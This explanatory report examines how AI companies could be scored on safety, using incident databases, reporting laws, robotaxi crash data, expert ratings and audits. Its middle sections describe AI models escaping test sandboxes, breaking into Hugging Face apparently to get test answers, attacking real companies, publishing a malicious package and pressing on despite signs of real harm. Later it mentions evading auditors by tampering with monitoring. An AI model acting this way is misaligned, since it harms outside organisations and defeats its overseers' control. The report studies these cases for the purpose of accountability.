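Wiseman's proposed credit bureau for carriers could start from government files on crashes and inspections. Anyone scoring AI companies on their incidents would have less to work with: databases that volunteers and software build from news stories, reports that a few laws require, and federal crash reports for self-driving vehicles.

### Databases built from the news

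The AI Incident Database, one of the largest databases of its kind, collects alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a news story through a web form, and editors review it and group it with other stories about the same event. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that crawls the web for similar stories and classifies them (Wei and Heim, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

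An event normally has to reach the press before it can enter the record. AIAAIC, another public database, makes publicity part of its definition of an incident. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and that almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than benefits software that underpays people, at least until someone investigates the underpayments.

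The interests of a few volunteers also shape the data. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that, as of May 2024, seven submitters (counting all anonymous ones as one) had supplied 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

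Large companies account for many of the entries. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents involved at least one of 16 large technology companies. Agarwal and Nene counted incidents by the organisation that had deployed the system. Tesla had the most, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Cruise, which ran robotaxis, had 12. A ranking by count would therefore make Tesla look about three times as dangerous as Cruise. But Tesla had sold millions of cars, while Cruise had fewer than a thousand robotaxis, so a ranking by incidents per vehicle would make Cruise look far more dangerous. Reporters also watch driverless cars more closely, and neither ranking would adjust for that.

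The databases also differ in what counts as an incident. AIAAIC has an entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and another about scientific journals publishing introductions written by AI. Agarwal and Nene doubt that the second entry meets the OECD's definition, which requires harm or a breach of human rights. They also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either database, and the two share only six data fields.

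In 9.4% of the AI Incident Database's entries, neither the developer nor the deployer is known. Most of these entries involve deepfakes, which people can post anonymously. A score for companies would have to leave these entries out, so the makers of the tools behind the deepfakes would look safer.

These databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they cannot show how often things go wrong at a particular company, which a score would need.

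### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report could bring in events that journalists never hear about. The main laws differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
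| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for the most disruptive events | National regulators |

The 24-hour limit comes from a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, and the New York deadline from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

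California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, lists three kinds. Two require a death or injury, either because someone tampered with or stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some deception by a model also counts.

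The law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal hacking test. The models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A score based only on California's mandatory reports would therefore have left out one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

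Even a lower threshold would not give buyers a score, because the reports that reach Cal OES, the state's emergency office, are confidential and its public summaries will not name companies. The state knows the names, so it could use a private score to decide which developer to examine first, much as FMCSA has done with freight carriers since 2015. At present it would have very little to base that score on. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

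A score could also lead companies to report fewer incidents. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few systems are meant both to learn from accidents and to hold companies accountable for them, because the two goals call for different designs. Pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes more readily if they do not expect a fine, so the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. A public score is a kind of penalty, so a company would probably submit fewer voluntary reports if it knew they would count against it.

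Mandatory reports are a better basis for a score, but only if someone can tell when a company fails to report an incident. Aviation shows how this might work, because several groups report collisions between airliners and wildlife. Researchers estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. In AI, the obvious second source is the organisation that was harmed. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models.

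### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Automated driving has the best incident records of any AI product. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles and of cars that steer and control their speed while a person supervises. NHTSA publishes most of the data with the companies' names.

The agency relaxed the rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They must report a minor crash of a self-driving vehicle only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. A company's reported total could therefore have fallen that summer even if its vehicles crashed as often as before. Anyone scoring companies over a two-year window would have to apply the newer reporting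 criteria to the older crashes too.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use these reports to make a broader argument. They accept that records collected for monitoring can be accurate and useful, but deny that this makes them fit for comparing companies. They describe several ways the comparison can fail:

- **Construct.** The recorded event may be a poor measure of safety. A minor scrape and a dangerous manoeuvre that happened to hit nothing are different things, and only the scrape gets reported.
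- **Exposure.** One company may have had more opportunities for an incident than another.
- **Domain.** One company's vehicles may drive in sunny suburbs and another's in a crowded city centre.
- **Capture.** A company whose cars send back detailed data learns of crashes that another company never hears about.
- **Governance.** The company being judged often controls the data and may choose what to compare itself with.

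Lin and colleagues treat exposure as part of the claim, not a later correction. "Company A has fewer crashes than company B" could mean fewer per vehicle, per mile or per passenger trip, and a company could rank first on one measure and last on another. A scorer should therefore decide what the score should show before choosing the denominator. Lin and colleagues propose recording this in an evaluation contract, a written statement of what is being compared, the exposure and conditions covered, how the data arose and who had access to them.

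An incident rate can mislead even when the exposure is known. For years, companies testing automated vehicles in California reported both their test miles and their disengagements, which are times when the automated system gave up control or a human driver took over. Journalists could easily calculate disengagements per mile from these reports. But the companies chose their own routes, so one that tested on quiet roads could have a better rate than one with better software. The state's motor vehicle department did not intend the reports to be used to compare companies.

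The argument is sound, but Lin and colleagues present no new data and do not say how much mismatch a score can tolerate. Every comparison has some mismatch: FMCSA's categories mix strict and lenient states, yet the flagged carriers as a group still crash more than others. Mismatches matter most when a small difference between two companies' scores decides which one wins a contract.

### A comparison with known miles

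The robotaxi company Waymo has produced the kind of comparison that Lin and colleagues consider stronger. In a 2024 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars' crashes with benchmarks for human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The study covered 7.14 million miles that the cars drove in those areas without a human at the wheel.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
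|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | About 80% lower |
| Crashes reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |

At these rates, Waymo had about 4 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 20. Luck alone would almost never produce so large a gap. The result could still be wrong if the benchmark is, for example if the human drivers used more dangerous roads or the estimate of how many of their minor crashes go unreported was inaccurate. In 2025 Waymo's researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

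Comparing rates of fatal crashes takes far more data. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average only 0.07 in 7.14 million miles, so a record without deaths over that distance is almost no evidence of safety. A company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its record had only a 5% chance (e^−3) of occurring at the human rate.

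The study also depends on Waymo's own mileage data. Lin and colleagues do not think this invalidates it, since an outsider could not have done the study with public crash reports, but they want the methods to be open and independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible. Auditors could also check the mileage by reading odometers, as they can in trucking.

### Sessions, tasks or hours

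Chatbots and agents have no direct equivalent of a vehicle's mileage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, looks for an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. It combines four measures of incidents: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and separate disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts, removed content and similar actions. It then compares these with usage, measured by users, messages, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and business spending on access to models.

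Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19 times its starting level, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. With any single source left out, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

The choice of numerator and denominator matters more when a score uses only one of each. Database incidents divided by business spending fell by 91% over the two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports divided by its daily messages, the only pairing from a single company, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. They also warn that news coverage grows with public interest in AI, and that routine failures may attract less coverage as people get used to them.

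This evidence suggests that known incidents have grown more slowly than use. It does not help rank companies, because most of the figures cover the whole industry or are available for only one or two developers.

Even with perfect logs, the scorer would have to choose a denominator, and that choice could reverse the ranking. Suppose one company runs a chatbot and another runs an agent that works alone for hours:

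| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents in a month | 50 | 5 |
| Sessions or tasks | 100 million | 1 million |
| Average length | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Incidents per million sessions or tasks | 0.5 | 5 |
| Incidents per million hours | 10 | 1 |

The agent is ten times as dangerous per task but a tenth as dangerous per hour. For harmful advice, conversations are probably the better denominator, because each one is a new chance to mislead somebody. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, a better denominator would be the number of actions it takes outside its own workspace without a person's approval. An agent has far less opportunity to do harm when someone approves every payment than when it runs unattended overnight. A scorer would also have to compare similar systems, since a coding agent and a companion chatbot cause different kinds of harm.

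Some of these denominators would be easy to inflate. A carrier that overstates its mileage is lying, but a developer could honestly report more sessions after splitting each task among ten helper agents. Token counts can be inflated too, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through the same question.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents. Anthropic added a fourth in a later assessment.

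All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Runs | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
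| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 1 | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | 1 | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | 1 | No more severe than the others, in Anthropic's preliminary view |

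A scorer could count four incidents, seven runs or, for Mythos 5 alone, 15 affected systems. The number also depends on which cases the scorer includes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. If each event counts once, the attack on Hugging Face is a single incident, although about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

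The rate is even less certain than the count. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Counting the fourth incident, the total is seven harmful runs, or 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, even though Anthropic had found one more harmful run. The most informative denominator would be the number of hacking exercises in which a model could reach the internet when it was not supposed to, but Anthropic has not published that number.

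### How a count would punish disclosure

Anthropic reached two of the first three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its records, those incidents might never have become public. Asking METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate raised Anthropic's count from three to four, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

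Suppose two developers each have ten incidents like these in a year. The first searches its logs and discloses the eight it finds, while the second waits for complaints and receives one. The next year, the first developer has only five incidents and finds and discloses them all, while the second again has ten and receives one complaint. A score based on the number of reported incidents would still make the first look five times as dangerous as the second. The easiest way for the first developer to improve its score would be to search less.

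KQED noted in July that other leading developers might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta has since disclosed one, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on a German website, according to Mission Local. A ranking made on 31 July would have put Meta ahead of Anthropic only because Meta's incident was not yet public.

One partial remedy is to record who found each incident. An intrusion that the victim had to discover suggests weaker monitoring by the developer than one the developer found and reported itself. Anthropic's three July incidents would then count less heavily than the attack on Hugging Face. But a developer that gets credit for reporting its own incidents could still benefit from hiding the worst ones, so the credit would work only if outsiders could inspect the logs.

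### Who was to blame

One candidate is the test operator, Irregular, which built the exercises and chose a fictional company name that matched a real website. If its environment had been sealed off as planned, none of the four incidents would have happened. But Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies and says either could have checked the connections or watched the logs more closely. Anthropic also wrote instructions that said the models had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits.

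In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After a closer look, it concluded instead that its models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

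The reruns also help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its circumstances. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, so better instructions might have prevented some of that damage. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are a better way to compare the models than the incident count, because every model faced a similar situation. They are a less certain guide to real behaviour, because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation before doing anything harmful.

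Anyone designing a score for models would also have to choose between measuring harm and measuring conduct. In July, Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact. In its later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how far the model went to publish the package. Which of the two models scored worse would depend on whether the score measured harm or conduct.

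FMCSA's rule for violations that are entirely someone else's fault would not settle this case, because the operator, the developer and the model all contributed. A score for developers could reasonably count all four incidents against Anthropic, which trained the models, chose the test partner and ran the models without their usual safeguards. A score for deployed products should probably leave the incidents out or give them little weight, because Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three it has studied in depth.

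News-based databases would have trouble keeping up with such changes. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to make clear that the models had not escaped from their test environment. An editor who used the first version would have recorded the wrong cause, and one who used Anthropic's July account would have recorded a cause that Anthropic later revised.

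Most of what is known about the four incidents also comes from Anthropic, which is one of the parties that might be to blame. Irregular told Axios in July that its investigation was still under way. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. FMCSA's reviewers can usually tell from a police report, and perhaps a video, whether a crash was preventable. To judge these incidents fairly, a reviewer would need the full transcripts, the configuration of the test machines, and the messages in which the two companies agreed how to set them up.

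## Grading AI companies by expert panel

A rating can avoid questions of blame by grading a company's policies and practices instead of counting its incidents. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Institute has published four editions since late 2024, and the latest, from July 2026, grades nine companies from A to F.

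### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. They used company policies, model documentation, research papers, test results and news reports. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

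Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could rely mostly on test results and another on lawsuits.

The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight.

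| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | No |
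| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | No |

The Institute seems to round scores down when it assigns letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the company received a C+. OpenAI scored 0.02 below a C+, and the Institute's report gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

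If five reviewers graded each domain, each company received 30 grades. OpenAI would then have kept its C+ if two of its grades had been one step higher, and four such changes would have given Anthropic a B-. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is therefore very weak evidence that the company became less safe.

### What the grade measures

The reviewers mostly graded what companies chose to publish. The Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would probably get the same F in Risk Assessment as one that ran no tests. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators have even less to do with how a company operates: whether the company answered the Institute's survey, and whether its staff or leaders signed an open letter calling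 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Observed harm affects the overall grade mainly through the Current Harms domain. Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of benchmark results, and one is a record of publicly reported incidents and how the company responded. If reviewers had weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would have determined less than 2% of the overall grade.

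The reviewers clearly gave it more weight than that. xAI's model had the same average as Google DeepMind's on three of the four sets of benchmarks and did better on the fourth, but xAI got an F in this domain and Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers criticised xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of real people, including minors.

The incident record has some of the same faults as databases built from the news. It lists several deaths linked to ChatGPT but not the number of ChatGPT users, although reviewers have to judge on the grading scale whether failures are "occasional" or "frequent". For Mistral and DeepSeek, it includes cyberattacks on the companies themselves. For Meta, it includes a $375 million verdict about child safety on its platforms that was not specifically about AI.

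The scale for Risk Assessment also combines how well a company tests its models with how dangerous the models are. An A requires excellent testing and "no serious harm potential", so a company whose excellent tests reveal a dangerous model fits none of the grades.

No company got more than a D+ for Existential Safety. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-. The Institute includes the domain because leading researchers consider planning for extreme risks urgent and the main governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. That is a good reason if the grade is meant to inform regulators or the public about future systems, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more from the other five domains.

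Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also grades disclosure, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Its name makes this obvious, so a buyer is less likely to mistake a high score for a low rate of harm.

### How far the reviewers agree

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish how much they varied. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

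The published averages prove that reviewers disagreed on some grades. Mistral's score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- in Information Sharing contributed less than 1, so the other five domains must have contributed about 1 in total, even though Mistral's grade in each was F. Those five would have contributed nothing if every reviewer had given an F, so at least one reviewer must have given Mistral a passing grade in a domain where another failed it.

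The reviewers' comments suggest one cause. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of companies that publish little, while others noted that these companies had no reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

Even if the reviewers agreed on the grades, they could share a bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It let them set the weights so they could emphasise what they considered most critical, and it accepts that this makes grading less consistent. It could let reviewers keep that discretion and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming who gave them.

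### The survey and changes between editions

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, probably in part because companies that invest more in safety are more willing to answer questions about it. Z.ai, in fifth place, was only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

Answering can help a company by giving reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have, but it can also hurt. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests relate to its internal use of new models. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute's report lists this as a weakness. Companies that did not disclose their practice avoided this criticism.

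xAI had answered earlier surveys. It did not answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The scandal over Grok's images happened between the two editions, so the effect of the missing survey is impossible to isolate. The Institute could measure the effect by asking reviewers to grade each company on public evidence first, and again after reading its answers.

The Institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow a company over time. In 2026 it kept 35 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the Current Harms domain, so xAI's lower grade there may reflect the new indicators as well as its conduct. Reviewers give one letter for the whole domain, so nobody can recalculate the grade without the new indicators. The number of companies has also changed, from seven in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*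 (2025) to eight in the winter edition. Because reviewers use a fixed standard, the number of companies graded can affect Meta's rank but not its grade.

### How a company can dispute its grade

The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives an email address for feedback and corrections. The Institute does not describe an appeal process or a deadline for replying. It sent the evidence to reviewers on the day collection ended, and its account of the method does not mention letting companies check the evidence first.

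Some errors remained. The evidence on incidents includes an answer about emergency planning under Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered the survey. The answer matches Z.ai's. In another table, Google's model scores zero on a test for social bias, but its average of 0.87 excludes that test. If the zero is real, the average should be 0.70. Neither error is likely to have changed an overall grade much, but the companies could have spotted both in a few minutes.

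Mistral objected to the method itself, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. The Index does treat open weights as a risk in one indicator, since users can remove a model's safeguards, but it treats them as a privacy advantage in another, since users can run the model on their own machines. Open weights cannot explain most of Mistral's grade. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model and came fifth, while Mistral had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks and has not published the safety framework it promised in 2024.

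The Institute also wants the Index to change what companies do. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. More than half of the companies now answer it, which he took as a sign that they care. But they might answer because they care about safety or only because they care about their grade.

### SaferAI's written criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives its graders less discretion. It grades only companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. Its chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that at first companies were not even writing these plans down.

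In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% for a practice the framework does not mention to 100% for an exemplary one. A company gets more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores in three of the four areas, and another did so in the fourth. Two more researchers checked all the scores.

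Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what others already promise.

SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread. It cannot do that with a single letter grade from the Institute's panel. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

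Written criteria are easier to check, but they are limited to companies' promises even more than the Index is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good or the company follows it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. In July 2025, a table of SaferAI's criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 57% and Anthropic 7% for setting out how much risk they would accept. A second table, the Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), gave xAI 75% and Anthropic 25% for naming who is responsible for each risk. A buyer who relied on these two scores would have thought xAI was much more careful than Anthropic.

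SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so that scores can be compared over time, but small changes in wording may affect them. One criterion in the July table was whether a company had defined its risk tolerance for most risks, and in the later paper this became all risks. OpenAI's score for risk analysis fell from 34% to 28% between the two, although the company had last updated its framework in April 2025. The earliest ratings are even harder to compare, because SaferAI then graded companies out of 5, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains, and used all their public documents.

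SaferAI still updates its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Institute. The paper's scores do not cover the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which weakened its commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous.

Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made firmer commitments, while the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead based on a wider range of evidence.

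### Testing the grades against later incidents

The Volpe Center tested trucking scores against later incidents, but nobody appears to have done the same for either of these ratings. Simply counting disclosed incidents would be misleading, because it penalises companies that look for incidents and publish them. It would count against Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best grades and which both disclosed break-ins by their models within two months of the Institute's cut-off date.

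Nine companies are also too few to test convincingly whether grades predict incidents. If the companies were ranked by grade and by later incident rate, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the grade quite useful, the test would detect it only about one time in five. Combining several editions would help little, because they mostly cover the same companies and the grades change slowly.

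A fair test would have to fix the grades and the definition of an incident in advance. It would need to count incidents that outsiders can detect and divide that count by how much people use each company's models. Grading individual products instead of companies would provide many more cases.

Testing whether companies keep their commitments would be easier. SaferAI has already matched passages from 12 frameworks to its criteria. An auditor could take a random sample of the commitments in those passages, check which ones each company kept, and see whether companies with higher scores kept a larger share. But many of the commitments concern internal decisions and security, so the auditor would need access to records that neither SaferAI nor the Institute's reviewers have seen.

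## Audits and tests of AI developers and their models

Checking whether an AI company keeps its safety commitments requires records that the company does not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine these records, much as accountants examine a company's books. Six months later, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of the largest developers. Auditors would rely partly on model tests, which have become harder to trust.

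### What an auditor would check

The auditor would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Suppose a company says it tests every new model before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks. An auditor could rerun some of the tests, read the release checklist and interview the staff who approved the release. SaferAI's graders, who worked from published documents, could only check whether a company had made such a claim.

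The audit would cover deliberate misuse of models, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Most of these risks have no agreed, detailed criteria for judging them, so two AI auditors could disagree about the same evidence, whereas FMCSA investigators who find the same violations have to give the same rating. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often AI auditors disagree and publish the results.

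They also want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the company that built it. An auditor may examine a well-controlled public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only the company's staff use. The chatbot may become less safe after the audit if the company relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. A company with a secure public product may store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

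The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products could have found no faults and missed the problem. The auditors would therefore also look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. Computing records might reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned.

The disadvantage is that a buyer learns less about any one product from a finding about the whole company. A hospital choosing diagnostic software would still need evidence about that software in the form it will use.

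### The four assurance levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
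| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Safety documents, decision records, samples of training and test logs, staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, training data, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
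| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

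The level describes how far people can trust the auditor's finding, so a high-level audit could still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose that 30% of developers have a serious weakness. An AAL-1 audit finds it 40% of the time, an AAL-2 audit finds it 80% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A developer that passes the AAL-1 audit still has a 20% chance of having the weakness, compared with 8% for one that passes the AAL-2 audit. But a developer that fails the AAL-2 audit certainly has the weakness, and a buyer who saw only "AAL-2" could easily mistake that for a good grade.

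A company can pass even an AAL-2 audit by luck, because the auditor examines samples. If a company skipped a required safety check in 5% of its releases, an auditor who looked at 20 random releases would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Companies could fix problems before the findings were published, which is good for safety but would probably make the published findings look better than what the auditors first found. A company that fixed ten serious problems in the last month could get the same conclusion as one that never had them, unless the report listed the repairs.

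Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it applies to, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed significantly. An AI audit could be out of date within weeks, whereas a trucking company can keep a Satisfactory rating for decades without another review.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws on transparency and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the first parts of the law take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois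 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois's audit requirement applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Companies based elsewhere are covered if people in Illinois have access to their models, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell. Crowell counts only a handful of models above the threshold but cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030. A small company that trains a very powerful model would not be audited, nor would a bank or hospital that only uses one.

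The companies it covers should be able to afford an audit, since a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of their revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors is a more likely obstacle.

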